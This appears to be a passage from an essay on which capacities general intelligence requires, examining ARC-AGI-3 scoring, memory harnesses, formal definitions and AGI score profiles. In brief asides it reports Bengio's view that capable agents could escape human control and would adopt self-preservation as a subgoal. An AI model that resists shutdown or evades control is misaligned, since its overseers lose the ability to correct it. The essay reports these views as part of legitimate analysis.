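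(human baseline ÷ agent's actions)²

If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that needs 40 scores (20 ÷ 40)² = 25%, and one that needs 200 scores 1%. Without the square, the agent that needed twice as many actions as a person would get 50%. The foundation thought this was too generous because it would put a wasteful agent too close to one nearly as efficient as people. Squaring also discourages agents from trying everything until something works.

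Later levels count for more because they require more understanding. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. An agent that takes twice the human number of actions on every level scores 25% for the game. If it fails level 5, which carries 5 of the 15 points of weight, it scores about 17%. The final score is the average over all the games.

An agent can also gain a little by being faster than people. The formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, so a level can be worth up to 132%, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. A fast level can therefore make up for a slow one, but no game can score more than 100%. An agent with a perfect total must have finished every level, but it may have been slower than the baseline on some.

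As with ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's figure of 100% for people means only that at least two testers finished each game. Testers who gave up on a level didn't affect its baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 100%

At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of four leading models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why later models also failed. The most common problem was "true local effect, false world model". For instance, a model would correctly identify that a key rotated an object but be wrong about how the game as a whole worked.

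*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is perception rather than planning. That would weaken the test's construct validity, because its designers meant it to measure reasoning. The designers reply that Opus 4.6's score on one game rose from 0% to 97.1% when it used a harness from Duke University, with the grids in the same format. But the harness let the model analyse its past observations with Python code, which could have helped it to see objects as well as to reason about them. The result therefore shows that a model can succeed with this format, but it doesn't show that perception is easy.

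Scores rose quickly over the next eight months. The table shows results on the semi-private games, with two kinds of harness. The September figures come from ARC Prize, and most of the later ones come from Faisal's report on the foundation's December announcement.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
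| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 announcement | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 announcement | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 79% figure comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). The two figures for Fable differ only slightly, and Fable led on the standard harness by either one.

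With OpenAI's harness and the maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when they finished a game. The model's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

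The competition is harder because each entry must run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and that Yi-Chia Chen, who won on ARC-AGI-2, came second. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent to score 100%, and that prize is still unclaimed.

### What each harness remembers

GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ by almost 30 points because the harnesses keep different things in memory. A reasoning model works through a problem in private before it replies. With the standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over from one action to the next. The provider's harness, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the private reasoning. When the conversation gets too long, this harness replaces the older parts with a summary, which is called compaction.

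OpenAI argued for these settings in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 grids at once.

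GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past level 1 under the official harness.

François Chollet, who designed the test, largely accepted this argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He considers general settings that any customer can use fair if testers report the settings and the cost, although differences between providers' settings make comparisons less equal. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

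The argument for the standard harness is that it treats every model the same. The foundation also thinks that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with only its own notes. Outsiders can read those notes, whereas OpenAI's harness preserves reasoning that even the foundation can't see.

But scores on the standard harness depend on note-taking as well as learning. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on it with reasoning turned off and 17.5% with low reasoning effort. One possible explanation is that, with private reasoning turned off, the model thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps for later turns. If so, the lower score is partly due to the harness discarding the model's private reasoning.

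The provider's harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers didn't forget their thoughts after every key press and customers normally use the models with these settings. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies, though it may favour models that write good notes.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. Constantin also notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness even with reasoning turned off. Both warnings are fair, but the title overstates the harness's effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with the same two memory features and on the easier public games, so most of the difference between that score and 99.9% must come from the model.

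*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. They reached about 99% with Claude models, but they used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better score. The ARC Prize Foundation never puts public-game scores on its official leaderboard, because developers can study those games in advance. To illustrate this, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

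A specialised harness can also help in one game but not in another. The Duke researchers developed theirs on three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a game outside those three, but the score on another game stayed at 0%.

### What a high score shows

A high score on the hidden games is good evidence of flexibility, because the player has never seen the games and each level adds something new to rules the player has only just learned. Preparation is still a concern, since GPT-6 Astra came out more than five months after the test's launch, long enough for a developer to train a model on thousands of artificial games in the same format. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes such training as a way of overfitting to the test, and outsiders can't easily check for it.

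The evidence for world-modelling is stronger. An agent that finishes most levels in fewer actions than people must be predicting what its actions will do, because trying them all would take too many actions. GPT-6 Astra's notes show some of these predictions. In a game with several adjustable parts, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 stood for the parts' colours.

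ARC Prize also ran the model in a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and for guards that moved. It wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. The world-modelling criterion requires a system to correct its model of the world when events contradict it. However, the human testers had no coding tools.

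The agent in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) has to state what it expects before each batch of actions, so each batch also tests its predictions. It scored 50.2% on the public games with GPT-5.5 and 85.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester could use predictions like these to measure world-modelling directly, which the official score doesn't do.

ARC Prize notes that the games are all deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that an agent could learn how slippery a floor is, or ignore a noisy television.

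Players infer their goals rather than choose them. The paper describes goal-setting as deciding what to aim for, based partly on the agent's "own intrinsic drive". But the designers fixed the winning condition of every level, and at launch the instructions to each model included "Your goal is to win." Inferring a goal from a few coloured shapes is impressive, and it puts these agents on the third rung of goal setting. An agent that chose its own goal, such as drawing a sailboat with the blocks, would be closer to the top rung but would lose points.

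ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test self-awareness, since nobody asks the player how confident it is or whether it can finish the next level. The standard harness does reward one piece of self-knowledge, because a model that knows it will forget its private reasoning has a reason to write better notes. But a model could also take good notes out of habit. A better test would be to ask the model before each level how many actions it expects to need, then compare its answer with the number it uses.

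### Exploring without curiosity

A player has to explore to win, but that doesn't mean it has to be curious. Rudakov and colleagues built a program for the preview version that explores without learning. It divides the screen into patches of colour and ranks them by how likely they are to be buttons, using features such as size and colour. It then maps the game as a set of points joined by lines, where each point is a screen it has seen and each line is an action that leads from one screen to another.

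If the current screen has a promising action the program hasn't tried, the program tries it. Otherwise it takes the shortest known route to a screen that has one. Once it has tried every promising action on all the screens it knows, it moves on to less promising ones.

In eight-hour runs, the program solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six games. When limited to 4,000 actions per game, it solved 19, compared with 9 for a player that chose at random. The organizers tested an agent based on GPT-4.1, an older language model, on three games, and it solved 5 levels, one fewer than random play. In the official preview competition, the program solved only 12 levels in those three games because a bug trapped it in a loop, but it still came third.

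Defenders of curiosity could reply that a preference for untried actions is a crude reward for novelty. The program does look for new things, but like the system that presses every new button once, it doesn't favour the ones it can learn from. It also stores what each action did on each screen without forming a general model of how the game works, so it has to start again on the next level.

The preview ranked entries mainly by how many levels they solved, and the program could take up to 96,000 actions per game. Under the much harsher present scoring, a search that takes 5,000 actions on a level people finish in 50 would score 0.01%. In practice it would score nothing, because the foundation stops commercial models on a level once they have used five times as many actions as people take.

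Search can still do fairly well if its trial moves don't count. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) describes a competition entry that searches offline for a winning sequence of moves and then plays it. The entry scored 30% on the public leaderboard, but that result is little evidence of how an agent would explore a world where it couldn't try moves beforehand.

A high score under the current rules therefore requires an agent to choose informative actions, which the graph search did not do. But the agent may choose them only as a means of winning, as a mechanic tests a fuse to get a car started. Frieder's note-keeping agent, for example, works without a learned exploration policy.

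The scoring penalizes curiosity. Suppose an agent could finish a level in the human baseline of 20 actions but spends another 10 finding out what an unused object does. Its score for the level falls from 100% to 44%, unless what it learns saves actions later. Rudakov and colleagues also question curiosity rewards, because the most interesting parts of an unfamiliar game may have nothing to do with winning it.

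The same games could test curiosity better if the designers removed the winning condition and the instruction to win. An agent that still tried to find out what the keys did, and stopped once it knew, would be exploring for the sake of the information.

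## Whether each criterion is necessary

An agent can win every game in ARC-AGI-3 without taking any interest in objects it doesn't need. Anyone who calls that agent intelligent has a counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires curiosity, and similar cases could rule out any of the other four criteria. But people who disagree about what "intelligent" means will also disagree about which systems count as intelligent.

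### A definition that lists none of the five

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their definition of intelligence, success across a wide range of environments, into a formula. The intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, and Σ means we add up the results for every environment a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

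Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest descriptions of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the third environment and nothing in the others would score about 0.001. A learner that earned half the reward in all three would score about 0.079, roughly 80 times as much.

Legg and Hutter similarly rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a basic program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation and repeats that action nine times out of ten. The program would be hopeless at chess, but it ranks higher because it could learn something almost anywhere.

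The formula doesn't list any of the five criteria as a separate requirement. Flexibility is necessary because the formula adds up an agent's performance across environments, so an agent can score well only by coping with many of them. The other four matter only when they help the agent earn reward. Legg and Hutter illustrate this for foresight with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a little on every turn, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down earns more than resting. Climbing and then sliding earns over five times as much as resting for two turns, but an agent that considers only the next reward will never climb. They also treat consciousness as relevant only if it measurably affects performance.

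AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had devised earlier, achieves the highest possible score. It considers every environment a computer could simulate, favours the simple ones that fit its experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It therefore has an enormous number of world models. It explores only when it expects the information to earn more reward later. It doesn't choose its ends, because the environment determines what earns reward.

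AIXI can't model itself as part of the world. It considers only environments that a computer can simulate, and no computer can run AIXI because no program can calculate K, so none of those environments can contain AIXI. It does have a kind of self-knowledge, since it remembers its past actions and its probabilities reflect how unsure it is.

This works only because Legg and Hutter place the agent outside its environment, where nothing can damage it or drain its battery. They also make rewards part of the environment, because a perfect agent that controlled its own rewards would give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. AIXI therefore shows that one can define intelligence coherently without a self-model, but not that a physical machine could manage without one.

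### The case for requiring more

*What General Intelligence Requires*, by Subhomoy Bakshi of a law firm in New Delhi, lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, including curiosity, a self-model and the ability to form one's own goals. To qualify, a constraint must be necessary for any general intelligence and must not follow from another on the list.

Bakshi's main claim is that the constraints are "non-reducible", an idea from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Money can consist of coins, banknotes or entries in a database, so physics has no law that covers all money, and economics needs concepts of its own. Bakshi thinks the constraints on intelligence are separate in a similar way, so that solving one doesn't solve another. For example, a system could represent its present state in detail without having an identity that lasts from day to day.

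Even if this is right, it doesn't show that the constraints are necessary. Understanding a car's engine won't explain its radio, but the car runs without a radio. Bakshi needs a separate argument for necessity. Bakshi examines only six constraints in depth, such as causal reasoning and embodiment. Curiosity, the self-model and goal formation are among the other 17, which Bakshi calls candidates. Bakshi leaves open whether curiosity is required or is just one way to make a system explore, and says that whether self-generated goals are needed is one of the most contested questions in the field.

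Bakshi also points out that humans are the only general intelligence we can study. Someone who had seen only one house might think every house needs a chimney. The necessity requirement is supposed to exclude such incidental features, but Bakshi admits that it is harder to apply to some constraints than to others.

*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, by Giovanni Pezzulo and Michael Levin, gives autonomy a more basic role. Living things pursued goals long before they had nervous systems, and autonomy is the first of the five design principles the paper draws from biology. Pezzulo and Levin compare systems by their "cognitive light cones", the size in space and time of the largest goals they can pursue. A bacterium follows nearby sugar, while a person can work to stabilize food prices for the next century.

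When researchers move a tadpole's eyes to its tail, the nerves connect to the spinal cord instead of the brain, but the tadpole can still learn from what it sees. In newts, eight to ten cells normally form the wall of a kidney tubule. If researchers make the cells larger, fewer cells build the same tube, and a single enormous cell can form it by bending around itself.

These are good examples of flexibility but poor evidence that intelligence requires choosing one's own goals. The newt's cells reached a fixed result, a kidney, by a new route, without having chosen that result. This fits the definition that Pezzulo and Levin take from William James, "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". They also argue that organisms must find new problems and set new goals, because their problems change, as they did when animals first moved onto land. This is a strong argument about what life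 needs over millions of years, but a weaker one about a machine whose users can give it new goals whenever circumstances change.

### Prediction without goals of its own

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to leave goals out of AI systems because he thinks very capable agents could escape human control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories to explain data, and the other uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Its developers would train it to explain the world rather than to get results in it. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the idea, starts from the principle that a system can understand the world, however deeply, without having preferences about how it unfolds.

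A Scientist AI could help to design experiments without being curious, by calculating which of several possible experiments should be the most informative. It would also have some self-knowledge, since Bengio and colleagues would train it to judge how far to trust its own answers. But they suggest asking it about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence, because otherwise its forecast of an election, for example, might change the result.

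*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* doubts that a system could predict the world without being able to model itself. The doubt is reasonable when the system's output can change what it is predicting. If a published forecast persuades people to stay at home on election day, a system that ignores its forecast may get the result wrong. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio's team still excludes goals but restores part of the self-model, allowing the system to forecast the effects of its own answers provided it doesn't choose the answers to bring those effects about.

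The same paper puts any agency needed for creative thought into separate program code, which the predictor supervises. Someone who thinks intelligence requires goals could reply that the creative part of the system is then the part with goals. That is true if we count the code and the predictor as one system, although people would still choose the goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the work as a mathematical framework for safety, and a design on paper can't yet serve as an example of an intelligent system without goals.

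In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that we already have examples. They define general intelligence by breadth across subjects and depth within them. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they consider three levels of evidence, from lowest to highest: adequate conversation, expert work such as winning a gold medal at an olympiad, and revolutionary discoveries that few people ever make. They judged that leading language models had reached the first two.

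Chen and colleagues accepted that language models don't form independent goals, but denied that this mattered. They compared the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. When responding to the objection that language models lack world models, they argued that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. They did not call a world model unnecessary.

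Several readers objected in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Will Conner suggested that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations, and thought the oracle comparison needed much more argument. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues begin with a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, but later dismiss the demand for tasks that need a body as anthropocentric.

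Story's objection also applies to goals. Deciding what to work on is a cognitive task, and companies pay managers well to do it. The words "almost all" allow exceptions, but Chen and colleagues need a reason for making this one. The oracle example is part of a reason, since most people would call something intelligent if it could explain anything they asked about. But an imaginary oracle can answer without working anything out, so the example doesn't show whether finding the answers requires goals.

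### Four thousand problems that other people chose

A more realistic test case came in October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems, none of which it had chosen itself.

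These results fit the oracle comparison well. The model only responded to questions, but it answered some that mathematicians had not. The results also help answer an objection that the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised on Daily Nous. He argued that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent, since only the people who filled it in would have done any thinking. But nobody could have filled in answers to problems that nobody had solved. Maudlin's broader point, that it matters how a system produces its answers, still holds.

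Those who think intelligence requires choosing one's own goals can reply that mathematicians had already done important work by noticing the problems, stating them precisely and deciding they were worth solving. Pezzulo and Levin would call this problem-finding, and David Deutsch considers it essential to general intelligence. Bakshi could add that a mathematics problem tests reasoning but not the other constraints.

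The two sides can agree on what happened. The results are strong evidence that a system can solve difficult problems without choosing its ultimate goals, but they don't show that it can do so without any goals. A long proof usually depends on intermediate results that the original problem doesn't mention, so the model would have had to decide which ones to try to prove.

Choosing problems also matters less when each attempt takes little time. A mathematician who may spend ten years on one problem has to choose it carefully, whereas OpenAI could try 4,000 and accept failure on nine out of ten. Somebody still had to compile the list, because there are infinitely many true statements about numbers, most of them of no interest, and a system that tried to prove them all would never finish. But whoever solves the problems doesn't have to choose them.

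The release also shows how other tools can make up for limited self-knowledge. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). The model had evidently not caught the mistake. But about 45% of the papers came with code that a proof checker could verify, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). A mathematician can rely on a checked proof even if the model that wrote it is a poor judge of its own work.

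### Whether one capacity brings others with it

If every flexible agent also had the other four capacities, there would be little point in listing them separately. World-modelling comes closest to following from flexibility, because Richens and colleagues proved that an agent competent at a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned how its environment behaves.

An agent whose only goal is reward will also explore if it plans far enough ahead. Legg and Hutter describe two agents, one of which soon finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 on every turn and sticks to it. The other explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 on every turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900.

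Curiosity, by contrast, doesn't seem to come automatically with competence, since the agents that ignored a file containing the solution to their task could still complete many tasks.

An agent that pursues goals competently also sets subgoals. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a blogger who wants more subscribers and so decides to write an insightful post. They expect capable agents to adopt self-preservation as a subgoal too, because it helps them achieve their other goals.

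It's less clear whether intelligence brings goals with it. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that systems with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so goals are unlikely to appear by accident. But developers don't pick predictors at random. As his team points out, language models learn from text written by people, who have goals, and can imitate those people. Goals could therefore accompany intelligence in practice even though prediction doesn't require them.

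In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi proposes a test of whether two capacities are separate. He predicts that progress in connecting symbols to the world won't carry over to causal reasoning. The prediction would fail if scores for the two had a correlation above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models. Researchers could run the same test on the five criteria, but it wouldn't fully settle whether they are separate, because different things can be correlated, as height and foot size are. Two scores might also rise together because developers trained their models for both.

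Bakshi took the drop in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 as an example of skills failing to transfer. That example is weaker now that the best models do well on both tests.

### Which criteria survive

*The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes calling a system AGI as a choice of category, useful only if it helps us see the system clearly. Much of the disagreement over the five criteria comes from using one word for two categories. "Intelligent" can mean able to solve a wide variety of problems that other people set, or able to run one's own life without being assigned tasks, as animals and people do.

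Flexibility and world-modelling survive as minimal criteria on the first meaning. All five have a much better claim on the second.

| Criterion | Solving varied problems on request | Running one's own life |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Necessary | Necessary |
| World-modelling | Necessary for long tasks | Necessary |
| Self-awareness | Useful, but others can supply part of it | Necessary for one's own state and situation |
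| Curiosity | Not necessary | Probably necessary if future needs are unpredictable |
| Goal setting | Subgoals only | Chosen ends, at least when old goals stop working |

The best candidate for an intelligent system without flexibility is Maudlin's look-up table, if its makers had somehow prepared it for every situation. Legg and Hutter would accept it as intelligent, because they judge intelligence only by performance. But the table might have to be larger than the visible universe, so whether it counts as intelligent doesn't affect any machine anyone could build. Chen and colleagues deny that an intelligent system has to learn quickly, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. This counts against using Chollet's measure of learning efficiency as a threshold, but not against requiring some ability to cope with new tasks.

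A simple robot vacuum cleaner can clean a room without a world model by turning whenever it hits something, but few people would call it intelligent for doing one easy task. Problems that take many steps do require a world model, because the solver has to anticipate where each step will lead.

Self-awareness is harder to judge. After a stroke, some people sincerely deny that one of their arms is paralysed, though they may reason well about other things. They lack one important piece of self-knowledge, but it's difficult to find an intelligent person who has none. A machine that solves problems for others can rely on them to check its answers and keep it running, but one operating independently would have to notice when it was running out of power or attempting something beyond its abilities.

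People can lose their curiosity without losing their intelligence. A severely depressed engineer may take no interest in anything new and still be able to find the flaw in a bridge design. People may need curiosity to learn engineering in the first place, but a language model can learn from what curious people have already discovered. It would need more curiosity of its own if it had to prepare for needs that nobody had foreseen.

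A system that solves problems for others needs subgoals, but it doesn't need to choose its own final goals, as the mathematics results show. Even an organism that lives independently doesn't always need to choose them, since a bacterium survives with goals that evolved. Choosing final goals becomes necessary when circumstances change so much that the old ones no longer help and nobody else is there to supply new ones.

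## Whether the five are enough, and where to set the pass mark

Someone who requires all five capacities still has to say how much of each is enough. Otherwise a very simple program can meet all five criteria.

A hypothetical program moves around a grid of 25 squares, with walls between some of them. It starts with no information about the walls. For each square and each of the four directions, it records where the move led, which makes 100 entries. Each entry has a confidence figure, which starts at 0, rises to 1/2 after the first try, and then rises to 2/3, 3/4 and so on each time the move has the same result. If the result changes because someone has moved a wall, the program replaces the entry and resets its confidence to 1/2.

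The program's only reward equals any rise in confidence. The first try of a move earns 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. The program picks the square whose four moves would earn the largest total reward and uses its records to plan a route there.

In a weak sense, this program meets all five criteria. It adapts when the walls move, keeps track of which predictions it can rely on, predicts the result of each move, seeks information that no outside task rewards it for finding, and picks its own targets. But a student could write it in an afternoon, and few people would call it intelligent.

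If a door opens only for a player carrying a key, the same move from the same square sometimes works and sometimes fails. The program can't learn the rule because it has nowhere to record the key. A door that opened at random would be even worse, because the program would earn another bonus whenever the door did the same thing twice in a row. It would keep going back, like the agent with the noisy television.

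The standards suggested earlier for self-awareness and curiosity would exclude the program, because they require success across several subjects or settings. Adding more criteria could also exclude it.

### What fuller lists add

Two recent lists are much longer. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's ten faculties for artificial general intelligence (AGI): perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition.

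*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws ten domains from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in the theory, of which Hendrycks and his co-authors left out six that are physical or sensory.

| Criterion | Nearest items in Burnell and colleagues | Nearest items in Hendrycks and colleagues |
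|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Cognitive flexibility, learning, fluid reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning, including card sorting |
| Self-awareness | Metacognition, including knowledge of one's limits and habits | Avoiding hallucinations |
| World-modelling | Causal problem solving, intuitive physics, planning | Judging whether a video is physically plausible, planning |
| Curiosity | None | None |
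| Goal setting | Goal setting and maintenance | None; planning towards a given goal comes nearest |
| No close counterpart | Perception, generation, attention, social cognition | General knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, hearing, speed |

Goal setting has its own entry in DeepMind's appendix, but the one-sentence definition doesn't require the goals to be the system's own, so a system that only set subgoals could do well on it. The nearest entry to curiosity is choosing a learning strategy, for example by dropping material one already knows in order to concentrate on the rest. That resembles seeking learning progress, but a student might do it only to pass an exam. Burnell and colleagues restrict their list to what a system can do and leave what it tends to do for separate study, so curiosity, as a tendency, was likely to fall outside it.

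The five criteria also leave out creativity as a separate faculty, because people disagree about how to judge it. Creativity may not be a single ability either. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that the best model at creative problem solving wasn't among the top five in any other creative domain.

The grid program would fail almost everything on both lists, but so would some intelligent beings. A person deaf from birth would lose most of the points for hearing. Both lists describe human-level general intelligence, a much higher standard than being intelligent at all.

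Memory and reasoning are the most serious omissions from the five criteria, but a demanding test of world-modelling already covers some of both, since a system can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar game without remembering what has happened and drawing conclusions from it. Social cognition is easier to leave out, because many people consider octopuses intelligent even though they spend most of their lives alone. The five are therefore nearly enough, provided that each test covers a wide range of situations.

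### The scores so far

Hendrycks and colleagues gave each domain 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing long-term memories.

GPT-5 also scored zero on card sorting, although earlier models had matched people at it when they could reason first. Hendrycks and his co-authors ran GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which the system decides how long to think, which may explain the difference. The failure lowered its total score by only one percentage point, because card sorting counts as a small part of reasoning. Anyone who considers flexibility essential would give card sorting far more weight.

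These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The website where Hendrycks and colleagues present their definition still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), an essay written with Laura Hiscott, co-author Adam Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast, but he didn't give them scores.

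DeepMind's framework produces a profile of scores instead of a total. For each faculty, testers give the system and a large sample of people the same private tasks under the same conditions, then report what percentage of the people the system beats. All the profiles in the paper are of imaginary systems, and no complete profile of a real one seems to have appeared since.

One obstacle is a shortage of good tests. In March 2026, Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a $200,000 contest to design tests for the five faculties where the shortage was greatest. These included learning, metacognition and executive functions, which cover most of flexibility, self-awareness and goal setting.

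### One set of scores, several verdicts

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that he gave no definition, test or threshold. Even with a test for each of the five capacities, he would have needed a rule for combining the results.

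Suppose a system scores 80 out of 100 for flexibility, 60 for self-awareness, 90 for world-modelling, 10 for curiosity and 60 for goal setting, and the pass mark is 50. The geometric mean below is the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together. The harmonic mean is 5 divided by the sum of 1/80, 1/60 and so on, which gives low scores even more influence.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
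| Average | 60 | Pass |
| Geometric mean | 48 | Fail |
| Harmonic mean | 32 | Fail |
| Lowest score | 10 | Fail |
| At least 50 on all five | Four of five | Fail |
| At least 50 on any four | Four of five | Pass |

The last rule resembles a proposal by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who listed ten very different tasks and would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Solving problems on request seems to require only flexibility and world-modelling. If those are the only two necessary criteria, the system passes comfortably.

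Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averages because they let a strength make up for a severe weakness. The first four rules in the table belong to one family. For n scores, each called s, the formula is:

(sum of all sᵖ ÷ n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean when p is −1, and approaches the lowest score as p falls without limit. Fourati's measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure. Its ordinary average is 58%, one point above the published total.

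The 24% is less objective than it looks. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, so its geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, should be zero. Fourati replaces the zero with one millionth and gets 16%. Replacing the zero with 1% would have given about 39%, although nobody could tell the two levels of memory apart in practice. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where its best version scored about 18%. This is weak support, because ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test long-term memory.

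Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a total score can mislead, citing a system that scores 90% overall but can't store memories. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores, which is good advice for researchers, but a profile alone doesn't determine whether the system has passed.

If the five criteria are minimal, each is necessary for intelligence, so no amount of world-modelling can make up for a lack of flexibility. That rules out averaging the scores or requiring only any four of the five. Each criterion needs its own pass mark, and the marks can differ. The system in the example would pass all five if the mark for curiosity were 5.

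A tester who also wants to rank systems can do so after applying the thresholds. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026) scores AI-written programs this way. A program that fails any essential check scores zero, and the rest get a weighted score. Of 54 attempts, 25 scored zero and 13 scored above 80. The best model's average of 39 shows little of this split.

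### How high to set each threshold

People are the obvious comparison, but the pass mark depends on which people are chosen. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, and a score of 100% requires mastery of every domain, which few graduates have. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They suggest that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of these people.

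Well under half of people would be above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. The real share would be larger because people who are good at one tend to be good at others.

The median is also too high a pass mark for a minimal criterion, as the average was for the ARC puzzles. Even a lower mark can exclude many people when there are several tests. If 95% of people passed each of five unrelated tests, 23% would fail at least one.

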